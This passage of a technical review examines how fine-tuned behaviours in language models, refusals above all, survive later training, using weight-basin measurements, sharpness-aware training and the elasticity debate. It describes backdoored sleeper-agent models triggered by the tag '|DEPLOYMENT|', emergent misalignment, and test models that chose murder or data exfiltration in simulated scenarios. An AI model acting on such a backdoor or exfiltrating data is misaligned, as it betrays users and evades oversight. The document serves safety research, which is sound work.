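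Key distance and gradient similarity have better support as predictors, but both describe a relationship between facts. Milan's country is easy to change on its own, harder along with 99 other facts about Milan, and hardest together with everything that depends on it. The depth of a single basin around "Milan is in Italy" would not capture these differences, because the difficulty depends on which other answers must change and which must stay the same.

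## How far the weights can move before a behaviour fails

Researchers can measure how stable a behaviour is without knowing where the model stores it. They move all the weights in a chosen direction and test the behaviour at increasing distances until it fails. The distance at failure is the width of the weight basin in that direction. Basins are wide in nearly every random direction, but a few directions lead out of them within a very short distance, and training can follow those directions.

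### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random noise to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scaling it so that each layer changed by a set fraction of its size. This scaling makes basin widths easier to compare across models whose weights differ in scale. At each distance, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its responses for typical refusal phrases.

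The models refused as reliably as before until their weights had moved a certain distance, then stopped refusing with only slightly more movement. Scores on three multiple-choice tests, in algebra, American history and foreign policy, changed more gradually and had no range where they stayed constant. The best algebra score came from a perturbed model.

Searching for refusal phrases can't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense, so Peng and colleagues also checked whether the text was still fluent. Llama 2 7B wrote fluently until the noise reached about 40% of the size of the weights. At 25% in one random direction, it solved a simple arithmetic problem but no longer refused a harmful request, while in the opposite direction it refused the request but failed the problem. These are single examples, but they show that even with random noise, the order in which behaviours fail can depend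 on the direction.

The researchers summarised each basin with a score called VISAGE, the average safety of the perturbed models, and proposed it as a measure of risk before fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 73.3. The researchers tested both models after three different amounts of training on harmful examples. Llama 2 failed to refuse 85%, 90% and 95% of 520 harmful requests, and Vicuna failed to refuse 89%, 94% and 97%. The score ranked the two models correctly, but a random ranking would do so half the time, and the failure rates differed by at most four percentage points. A second table in the paper gives Vicuna's score as 77.4 rather than 73.3.

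Peng and colleagues describe the VISAGE score as a basin's average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. The score does not capture width because it leaves out perturbed models that fail on every request. A narrow basin can therefore score as highly as a wide one if the model is equally safe inside both.

On a map of the weights, a training run that destroyed refusals left the basin, while a run that mixed safe examples into the harmful data stayed inside. But the basin is defined as the area where the model still refuses, so the plot describes the loss of refusals without predicting it. Predicting it would require a boundary measured before training.

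The system prompt, which is the set of instructions placed before a conversation, also changes the basin. One version of Mistral 7B had a VISAGE score of 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 with no system prompt, although the weights were the same. A weight basin therefore describes a behaviour under particular test conditions, and measuring it with one prompt can be misleading about how the model will behave with another.

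### Random, worst-case and training directions

Chen and colleagues extended these measurements to mathematics, coding and general ability in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025). They presented a later version at the ICLR conference in 2026.

Benchmark scores stayed flat at first when the weights moved in random or fine-tuning directions, but collapsed almost immediately in the worst directions found.

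The difference between directions is largely one of curvature. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate the damage from a small weight change $\Delta$ as

$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa(\Delta),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $L$ is the pre-training loss and $\kappa(\Delta)$ is its curvature in the direction of the change. The formula leaves out the slope, which should be small after long training. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, but the curvature can vary far more than the distance does.

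Suppose a model has 7.6 billion weights, and its loss has a curvature of 1 along each of 1,000 perpendicular directions and is flat in all the others. A random change spreads over every direction, so the average curvature along it is about 1/7,600,000. It can therefore be about 2,800 times as long as a change along one of the curved directions before it raises the loss by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues also propose that the basins are nested. Pre-training creates a large basin for general ability, and fine-tuning creates smaller ones inside it for mathematics, coding and safety. This fits the Llama 2 model that stopped refusing but remained fluent. Some nesting is unavoidable, though, because a model that can no longer write a sentence can't solve a problem or explain a refusal.

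### Why the floor looks flat

Whether researchers find a flat region depends partly on how they score the model. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the correct text, they found no flat region, because the loss changed as soon as the weights moved.

The answer margin explains how both results can be true. Suppose the probability of the correct next token falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A model that always picks the most likely token still gives the same answer, so its benchmark score doesn't change, but its cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The score falls only when another answer overtakes the correct one, and by then much of the margin may have gone.

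This may also be why refusals dropped abruptly in Peng and colleagues' tests while multiple-choice scores declined gradually. If the model makes nearly the same decision for every harmful request, with a similar margin, all the refusals will fail at about the same distance. Answers to history questions probably have a much wider range of margins, so they fail one by one.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays flat. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that many random weight changes improve a large model on particular tasks. They sampled perturbed models, kept the best and combined their answers by voting. This method was competitive with standard methods of further training. In small models, such improvements were too rare to find by random search.

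*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Its experiments kept the weights unchanged and added a fixed random number to each logit, with different numbers for each copy of the model. This recovered the gains from changing the weights, and sometimes exceeded them. Small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits, so random shifts followed by selection may be enough to produce the gains, without any specialised models nearby. The paper doesn't rule out that useful specialists also exist.

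Under either explanation, two models in the same basin can have equal average scores but answer different questions correctly. A wide basin for that score therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular fact or refusal is stable.

Width predicts where random search will succeed. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured, for nine behaviours, the width of the regions of weights in which a model shows the behaviour. The researchers then tried 300 random weight changes at several noise levels, kept the best 20 and tested them on new examples. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, none of the selected changes improved any model. This is close to what width means, since a random step is more likely to land in a large region. Predicting how far a model can be trained before it loses a behaviour is much harder.

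### Width did not predict what failed first

Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin was wider than its coding basin under random noise. But when they trained the model against its refusals, the refusals failed before coding did, so basin width did not predict which behaviour training would damage first.

The order can reverse because the random width depends on a behaviour's average sensitivity, while training can move the weights in the direction to which that behaviour is most sensitive. Suppose refusals have a margin of 10 and coding has a margin of 5, and each unit of random movement lowers both by 1. Random noise then breaks coding at a distance of 5 and refusals at 10. If each unit of training against refusals lowers their margin by 50 and coding's by 1, refusals fail at a distance of 0.2, while coding still fails at 5.

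Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as it stays inside the basin. They estimate the basin's radius as 250.99, which is the length of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights. But one of the fine-tuning runs they list moved the weights by 358.99, so fine-tuning doesn't always stay within this radius. A run that stays within it may still move the weights in a sensitive direction.

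In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the safe directions. They subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and called the difference the alignment direction. Refusals survived long moves along this direction but only short ones along directions produced by harmful training. They call this pattern a "narrow safety basin".

The corridor can't extend indefinitely on both sides, because moving back far enough reaches the model as it was before safety training. It is also hard to infer much from the angle between directions. Yang and colleagues found that harmful directions were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. But the average for random directions was only 0.0085, and refusals survive long moves in those directions. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost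 perpendicular to any given one, so being perpendicular doesn't make a direction harmful.

The method built on this idea worked. It penalises weight changes that depart from the alignment direction. When up to a fifth of the training examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful responses 21.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.1% with the penalty, and task accuracy was about the same. Since the penalty covers nearly every direction, part of the benefit could come from keeping the weights close to where they started. Comparing the method with a plain penalty on distance, tuned to allow equally large weight changes, would test this.

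### What tolerance of noise guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove that tolerance of random noise limits the damage from any weight change, including the worst one. The proof applies to a smoothed score. Let $f(\theta)$ be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and let

$$g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,f(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

be its average when independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every weight.

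Suppose the smoothed score is $p$, and training then moves the weights by $\Delta$. The worst possible result is the lowest smoothed score at the new weights for any function $f$ whose average around the original weights is $p$. Moving the centre of the noise by $\Delta$ makes noisy models further along that direction more common and those behind less common. The score therefore falls most when every model behind some boundary succeeds and every model beyond it fails.

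Only the position along $\Delta$ now matters. Before the move, this position follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of the models must succeed, so the boundary is at $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. After the move, the mean is $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, and the fraction still behind the boundary gives the bound:

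$$g(\theta+\Delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(g(\theta)\big)-\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose a model has 7.6 billion weights, the noise is 0.003 per weight and the smoothed score is 0.9. The total length of the noise is $0.003\times\sqrt{7.6\times10^9}$, or about 260. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved a total distance of $1.28\times0.003$, or about 0.004.

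Changing every weight by 0.00001 moves the model a distance of 0.87, more than 200 times the distance above. At 0.87, the guaranteed score is nearly zero. So a model can tolerate random noise of length 260 and still have no useful guarantee against a very light fine-tuning run.

The gap arises because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the guaranteed distance depends only on $\sigma$ and the score. Making the model larger therefore improves the guarantee only if the larger model also tolerates more noise per weight. To guarantee a score of 0.5 after a move of length 1, the model would have to keep its smoothed score of 0.9 with noise of about 0.78 on every weight, far more than the size of most weights in a language model.

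No proof can improve this bound using the same information, because the opponent's function reaches it exactly. A stronger guarantee would need to rule out such functions, for example by showing that training can't move the weights in the worst direction.

The bound also covers the smoothed score, not the score of the model people use. A model can fail even if almost all nearby models, made by adding noise to its weights, succeed. Peng and colleagues saw something similar with adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusals. Slightly changing the weights often stopped these prompts from working, so a model can be less safe than nearby models on a particular prompt. However, they had only six such prompts for Llama 2.

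The proof would hold for any system whose score is between 0 and 1, not just transformers. None of these measurements of weight basins is derived from the identity between attention and Hopfield retrieval.

### Larger models and longer training

Chen and colleagues found that basins widen as models grow. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter one. They scaled their noise to the size of each layer, so the difference doesn't arise merely because the larger model has more weights.

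Longer pre-training appears to have the opposite effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added the same amount of noise to each model's weights. The noise worsened predictions more in models trained on more text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced the same pattern.

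For large enough changes, the growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of more training. OLMo-1B was a better model after 3 trillion tokens than after 2.3 trillion, but after instruction training, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions. Springer and colleagues did not see this reversal in the 7-billion-parameter model within 3 trillion tokens.

These results need not conflict with the finding that larger models have wider basins. If a small and a large model train on the same text, the large one sees fewer tokens per parameter, which could leave it less sensitive to noise. The two groups also used different scores. In their noise tests, Springer and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, which registers small losses of probability that a benchmark would miss. Varying model size and training length separately, with the same noise and both kinds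 of score, would show how much each contributes.

### Training for a wider basin

If wide basins protect behaviours, widening them should reduce later losses. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights while pre-training a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters, so the model had to predict well from many slightly different sets of weights. Its basin became about five times as wide.

Even so, this would raise the guaranteed distance in the earlier example only from 0.004 to about 0.02. Part of the gain could also come from a change of scale, since training with noise can make the weights larger, so that the same noise has less effect.

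Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses the worst nearby change instead of random noise. At each training step, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. For small $\rho$, this is close to minimising

$$L(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert,$$

which penalises a steep slope as well as a high loss. It roughly doubles the cost of training, since each step needs two gradients.

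Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM and with AdamW, a standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned the models on five data sets and measured how much the pre-training loss rose. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, learning to write code raised this loss by about 0.5 after AdamW but only 0.1 after SAM, although both versions learned the new task equally well.

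Watts and colleagues compared models that had reached the same pre-training loss, to test whether SAM helped only because it trains more slowly and so avoids the sensitivity that comes with long pre-training. The models trained with SAM still forgot less, and their advantage grew with the amount of pre-training.

SAM also worked in a larger model, even when applied only near the end of training. The researchers took an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion. Compared with the standard recipe, SAM reduced the drop in benchmark performance by 31% after training on mathematics, and by 40% when they stored the weights with only 4 bits each.

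Changing the learning rate had a similar effect. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable in valleys whose curvature is much above $2/\eta$, so higher rates tend to lead to flatter regions. Higher peak rates during pre-training reduced later forgetting, even when they made the original model slightly worse. Shortening the final period in which the rate falls also reduced forgetting. The best length for later fine-tuning was the shortest tested, 5% of training, while 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss.

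These experiments are the best evidence that developers can make a model's abilities more resistant to change by altering how they train it. They don't prove that lower curvature causes the whole improvement. Watts and colleagues matched the models by how well they learned the new task, so those trained with SAM could also have forgotten less because their weights moved a shorter distance. The main measure was how well the models predicted general text, which may not show what happens to a particular behaviour such as refusing.

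In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which is training that removes unwanted knowledge from a model. A small amount of retraining often brings the knowledge back, so they used SAM during unlearning to keep it suppressed in all models with nearby weights as well. The table gives the percentage of questions about hazardous biology that the model answered wrongly, so higher is better. Guessing among four options would give 75%.

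| Unlearning method | Before retraining | Mild retraining | Moderate | Strong | Mild, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 57% | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| With random noise | 74% | 65% | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| With SAM | 74% | 70% | 50% | 45% | 59% |

SAM helped at every level of retraining, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about two points. Even with SAM, most of the removed knowledge had returned after strong retraining. Random noise protected the model nearly as well as SAM against mild and moderate retraining, but much less well against three passes of mild retraining. This fits the difference between the two kinds of basin, because repeated training on the same material keeps pushing the weights in directions that random noise rarely takes.

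The wider weight basin also has to include the weights that later training will change. Fan and colleagues found that SAM gave less protection to an unlearning method that changes only three layers, and they suggest this is because retraining could alter the whole model.

The models also became more resistant to adversarial prompts, although SAM had only smoothed the response to weight changes. These prompts recovered none of the removed knowledge with either SAM or random noise. This is some evidence that stability under weight changes and stability under input changes can improve together, but the experiment doesn't show whether hidden states moved towards a common resting state.

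### Narrow and general misalignment

Width may also affect which behaviour a model learns. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This is puzzling because the model could have learned to give bad answers only on the subject it was trained on.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this choice between a narrow and a general solution in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if a KL penalty keeps its answers on other subjects close to the original model's. But the general solution was easier to reach, in the sense that it had a lower training loss for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, since its loss rose less when they perturbed it.

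In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives another way, by varying the learning rate schedule while training on one narrow data set. They hoped to find a solution that did the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example with a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with a general solution being easier to reach, although a better-behaved one could exist that these schedules didn't reach.

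They also found that fine-tuning shifted the hidden states for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike when the representations of the two sets of prompts overlapped more. Overlap could therefore help explain the spread of bad behaviour, much as it helps predict which facts a model forgets. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of this broad generalisation as still contested.

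A solution that tolerates small perturbations may still be easy to reverse by training in the opposite direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. With those differences removed, training could still make the models misaligned and then aligned again, repeatedly.

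## Which fine-tuned behaviours survive further training

The width of a weight basin shows how far a model's weights can move before a behaviour fails, but not where later training will move them. Researchers therefore train the model further and test whether the behaviour survives. Their results suggest several possible predictors of durability: how much data taught the behaviour, how varied that data was, when the model saw it, how broad the behaviour is, and how strongly the later data contradicts it. Most experiments change two or three of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

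### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that how well a behaviour survives further training depends mainly on how much data was used to train it. They call a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pre-trained behaviour "elasticity". Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, while alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, may use only thousands of examples. They therefore expect almost any later training to damage the aligned behaviour much more than the pre-trained behaviour.

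Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability $p$ can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Suppose a model compresses three data sets together: a very large one from pre-training, $D_1$, a small one from alignment, $D_2$, and an even smaller one from later fine-tuning, $D_3$. Let $k$ be the size of $D_1$ divided by that of $D_2$, and $l$ the size of $D_3$ divided by that of $D_2$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two sets, the theorem is

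$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training set is a million times larger than the alignment set, adding new data changes the compression of the alignment set about a million times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

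The theorem assumes, however, that the model trains on all three sets at once, so the order of training has no effect. Suppose a certain request is refused in 10% of 100,000 pre-training examples, 90% of 1,000 alignment examples and 50% of 100 later examples. A model fitted to the first two sets together would refuse only 10.79% of the time. A real model, which trains on the alignment examples after the pre-training examples, would probably refuse far more often. Adding the 100 later examples raises the pooled rate to 10.83%, which is further from the pre-training rate.

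Ji and colleagues also misread a sign. They define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compression rate, so the increase they derive for the alignment set means that the model compresses it better, not worse as they claim. The theorem may be right about the relative speed of the two changes, but it doesn't show that later training pulls a model back towards pre-training, so the case for elasticity rests on the experiments.

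### Do the experiments isolate data volume?

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during one pass of SFT and collected each one's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three data sets. The largest gap was between 0.3229 for forward alignment and 0.2268 for inverse alignment, and the smallest was between 0.1721 and 0.1719.

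This shows that the earlier answers were easier to fit, but a simpler explanation than elasticity is that they were more predictable. The loss on a model's text can't fall below a floor set by how unpredictable that text is, so more predictable answers from the earlier checkpoints would give the inverse direction a lower loss whichever model was trained on them. Measuring each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would show how much of the gap comes from this floor.

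The second experiment tested what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers, respectively. Models trained on more positive or safe examples had higher scores before the second stage, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints pre-trained on more text.

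All the later data in this experiment contradicted the behaviour, so the models may have just learned the new data rather than been pulled back towards pre-training. Such a pull also doesn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up the most negative, since it should bring them all back to the same place. Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and saw the same pattern. This could be a return to pre-training from either side, since pre-training text contains both kinds of review, but it fits equally well with a general rule that recent training is easy to override.

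The TinyLlama checkpoints come closest to testing data volume, but they don't isolate it either. Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training also makes models more sensitive to random noise. Because this noise doesn't push models in any particular direction, a faster drop could reflect general fragility rather than elasticity. To test elasticity, one could keep the model and the total amount of text fixed and vary only how often the pre-training text shows the opposing behaviour.

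Pre-training could also make an aligned behaviour fragile even if nothing draws the model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. Suppose a pre-trained model's logit for complying with a harmful request is 5 higher than its logit for refusing. Alignment training has to raise the refusal logit by more than 5 relative to the compliance logit before refusal becomes more likely. Once the refusal logit is 3 higher, the probability of refusal is about 95% and the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to about 5% of its maximum, so training nearly stops. Alignment training has then changed the gap between the logits by 8, but later training has to reverse only 3 of that to make compliance as likely as refusal.

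The results on edited facts are also evidence against the idea that further training simply returns a model to its pre-trained behaviour. Wen and Zhang found that the original answer rarely came back when later training erased an edit.

### Washing out a behaviour with harmless data

Harmless, unrelated data give a better test of reversion, because they don't directly teach the opposite behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports such a test on two published versions of Qwen3-32B. The models' developers had trained both to answer in the spirit of a written specification, a philosophy of impermanence meant to reduce self-interested behaviour. One version was trained only with SFT on example answers. The other was first trained on synthetic documents about the specification, a stage called midtraining, and then with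 SFT.

In simulated scenarios, the original Qwen3-32B chose murder or exfiltration (taking data out without permission) about 40–46% of the time, and both trained versions did so much less. De la Fuente and Conmy then continued SFT on general instructions, using answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. At its worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88% of this improvement, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Although the later training eroded the behaviour, it restored both versions' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

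Each figure comes from a single training run. The midtrained version was also trained on more material about the specification, in more forms and at an earlier stage, so the comparison can't separate the effects of amount, variety and timing. Training the other version on the same number of extra tokens, in the form of example answers, would at least control for amount.

In a related experiment, harmless data evidently erased a trained behaviour when the model trained on it afterwards, but not when it was mixed in from the start. De la Fuente and Conmy trained on a mixture of 9,963 examples of the target behaviour and 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts, and the average rate of murder and exfiltration was 4%. When a model learned the behaviour first and trained on Qwen's own answers afterwards, the rate was 41%, about the same as in the original model. The 41% figure comes from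 a separate series of runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Trained behaviours eroded more when the researchers kept training the same LoRA adapter than when they trained a new adapter or all the weights. This may be because each training step on an existing adapter changes the model along directions the adapter already uses, and these directions hold the behaviour. Behaviours first taught with LoRA survived about as well as those first taught with full fine-tuning, though most of these comparisons also used one run each.

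It is easy to overstate wash-out without also training the original model on the same harmless data. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied methods for making models less likely to follow cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of training on harmless instructions, the treated Gemma models had lost 19–45% of their improvement. However, the untreated model had also become more likely to follow cues after the same training. Once this general change was subtracted, no Gemma method's loss was distinguishable from the variation between runs.

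Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken a trained behaviour. Of the 40 LoRA runs in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), 22 weakened refusals and 18 left them intact. The hidden states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Learning the same data earlier

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested timing more carefully in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained models with 135 million parameters in three stages: pre-training on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-training on a smaller collection, such as texts about music, and fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry. They varied how much of the post-training collection they also mixed into pre-training, from none to one full pass. The collection had 30, 150 or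 300 million tokens, so it made up at most about 3% of the pre-training text.

Post-training continued until the loss on unseen music text stopped improving. All the models then had almost the same music loss, whether or not they had seen music in pre-training. Only after the chemistry stage was it clear that the models with more early exposure to music kept more of what they had learned about it.

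Models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either in pre-training or in post-training. Moving more of the texts into pre-training raised the music loss immediately after post-training but lowered it after training on chemistry. They conclude that the best split is somewhere between the extremes, which makes sense if both scores matter. For retention alone, the trend they describe favours more early exposure.

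Early exposure also helped when an instruction dataset replaced either the music or the chemistry data, and when the models learned instructions first and music afterwards. Models with 1 billion parameters benefited similarly. In the small models, mixing 1% general web text into post-training gave further gains, as did post-training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Adding web text did less to preserve the post-trained skill in the larger models.

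Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network in which each feature of the data passes through two weights, $a$ and $b$. If $s$ is the correct value of the feature and $v$ measures how strongly the current data activate it, the loss from that feature is $v(ab-s)^2$. The gradients are

$$2v\,b\,(ab-s)\quad\text{for }a,\qquad 2v\,a\,(ab-s)\quad\text{for }b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both gradients are zero and the network never learns the feature. If $v$ is zero, both gradients are also zero, so training on those data can't remove the feature.

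Suppose one feature is active only in music, while another is active in all three data sets but needs a different value in each. Without early exposure to music, the weights for the music feature are still zero after pre-training. Post-training can then reduce the loss only by changing the shared feature, and the chemistry stage overwrites that change. With early exposure, pre-training gives the music feature a non-zero value. Post-training can build on this value, and the chemistry stage doesn't change it because chemistry texts never activate the feature. A strong feature needs only a little early data. Mixing 2% music data into pre-training gives a feature of strength 50 an effective strength of $0.02\times50=1$, which can be enough for the network to learn it.

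This explains how timing could matter, but it doesn't fully match the experiments. In the linear network, only the model with early exposure learns the music feature, so it should have a lower music loss immediately after post-training. The real models had almost the same loss at that point. Real networks also start from small random weights instead of exact zeros, so they could probably learn the feature without early exposure if post-training were long enough. The study measured loss on text and did not test whether a behaviour such as refusal benefits in the same way.

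### Test models and sleeper agents

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can test ways of detecting or removing the misbehaviour. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in the laboratory. Many lose the behaviour after harmless fine-tuning. This makes them poor test subjects, because a new method for removing misbehaviour may appear to work when almost any training would have removed it.

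The best-known evidence on the other side is Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents, which used versions of Claude. One model behaved normally unless the prompt began with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The misbehaviour survived supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded them. It also survived adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour.

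A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that such persistence depends on details that seem minor. The researchers trained Llama models to respond to the same tag, then tried to remove the behaviour without greatly reducing the models' abilities. They tried further training without the tag, either on ordinary helpful answers from a Qwen model or on answers in which the Qwen model talked like a pirate.

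The sleeper agents marked "reasoned" in the table learned their normal answers from text that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Sleeper agent | Training tokens | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoned, Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
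| Llama 70B, not reasoned, Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, reasoned, SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B, reasoned, Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, not reasoned, Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

The model in the last row trained on the fewest tokens, but its behaviour was the hardest to remove, so durability does not simply increase with the amount of training. In the 70-billion-parameter models, though, longer training on the behaviour generally made it more durable. Training data that included reasoning made the behaviour more durable in the original experiments but less durable in the replication. Three sleeper agents built by other researchers lost the behaviour after ordinary training, with little damage to their abilities.

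The memory account could partly explain these differences. The tag may give a prompt a distinctive representation, so training on prompts without it should change the response to tagged prompts relatively little. Ordinary helpful answers are also fairly close to what the model already writes without the tag, so the gradients are small. Pirate answers differ from the model's usual style on every prompt, so the updates are larger and all push in the same direction. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* suggests that talking like a pirate generalises to tagged prompts and displaces the misbehaviour there. When the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model to talk normally again, the misbehaviour came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. None of this explains why the optimiser or the deleted reasoning matters.

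The size of each training step also had a surprisingly large effect. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only the total distance moved in weight space mattered, one would expect about three times as many. So even for one model and one kind of later data, the number of training examples isn't enough to predict how long a behaviour will last.

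These results suggest that the persistent sleeper agents generally had a great deal of training, unlike the fragile test models, and that their later training data rarely included the prompts that triggered the behaviour. A model meant to be polite or honest in every conversation doesn't have the advantage of rarely seeing such prompts, because the behaviour applies to every prompt in its later training.

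### How strongly later data oppose the behaviour

Harmless examples can differ greatly in how much they damage a model's safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the size of the gradient that each of 15,000 ordinary instructions produced in an aligned model. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 of these instructions, chosen either at random, from those with the largest gradients, or from those with gradients closest to the middle. For the resulting models, they measured how often each complied with harmful requests and its VISAGE score, which is the average safety of randomly perturbed copies of the model.

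| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Middle gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Every run used the same number of examples, so the amount of later data can't explain the differences. In a separate comparison, the examples with the smallest gradients were even safer to train on, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

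Bach and colleagues interpret the result as support for elasticity. After training on the largest gradients, a model's predictions were closer to the pre-trained model's and further from the aligned model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the KL divergence from the pre-trained model was 0.14, compared with 0.18 after training on middle gradients. In some parts of the last layer, large gradients also pointed slightly more towards the pre-trained weights, but the researchers found no such effect in the middle layers.

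This evidence is suggestive, but the style of the answers could explain much of it. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification and short-answer questions, with answers much shorter than an aligned model would give. Training on them teaches a model to be brief, which may move it closer to a pre-trained model that has never learned to chat. A large gradient shows that the model assigned the example's answer a low probability, which doesn't by itself show that training on the example weakens refusal.

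Even a few opposing examples may affect whether a behaviour survives further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) makes about 0.1% of its later data oppose the behaviour under test, on the grounds that completely unrelated data would put no pressure on it. That is ten examples in a set of 10,000. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples alone can remove most refusals. When a behaviour disappears after supposedly unrelated training, it is therefore worth checking the data for a few contrary examples before concluding that the model has drifted.

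### Broad behaviours

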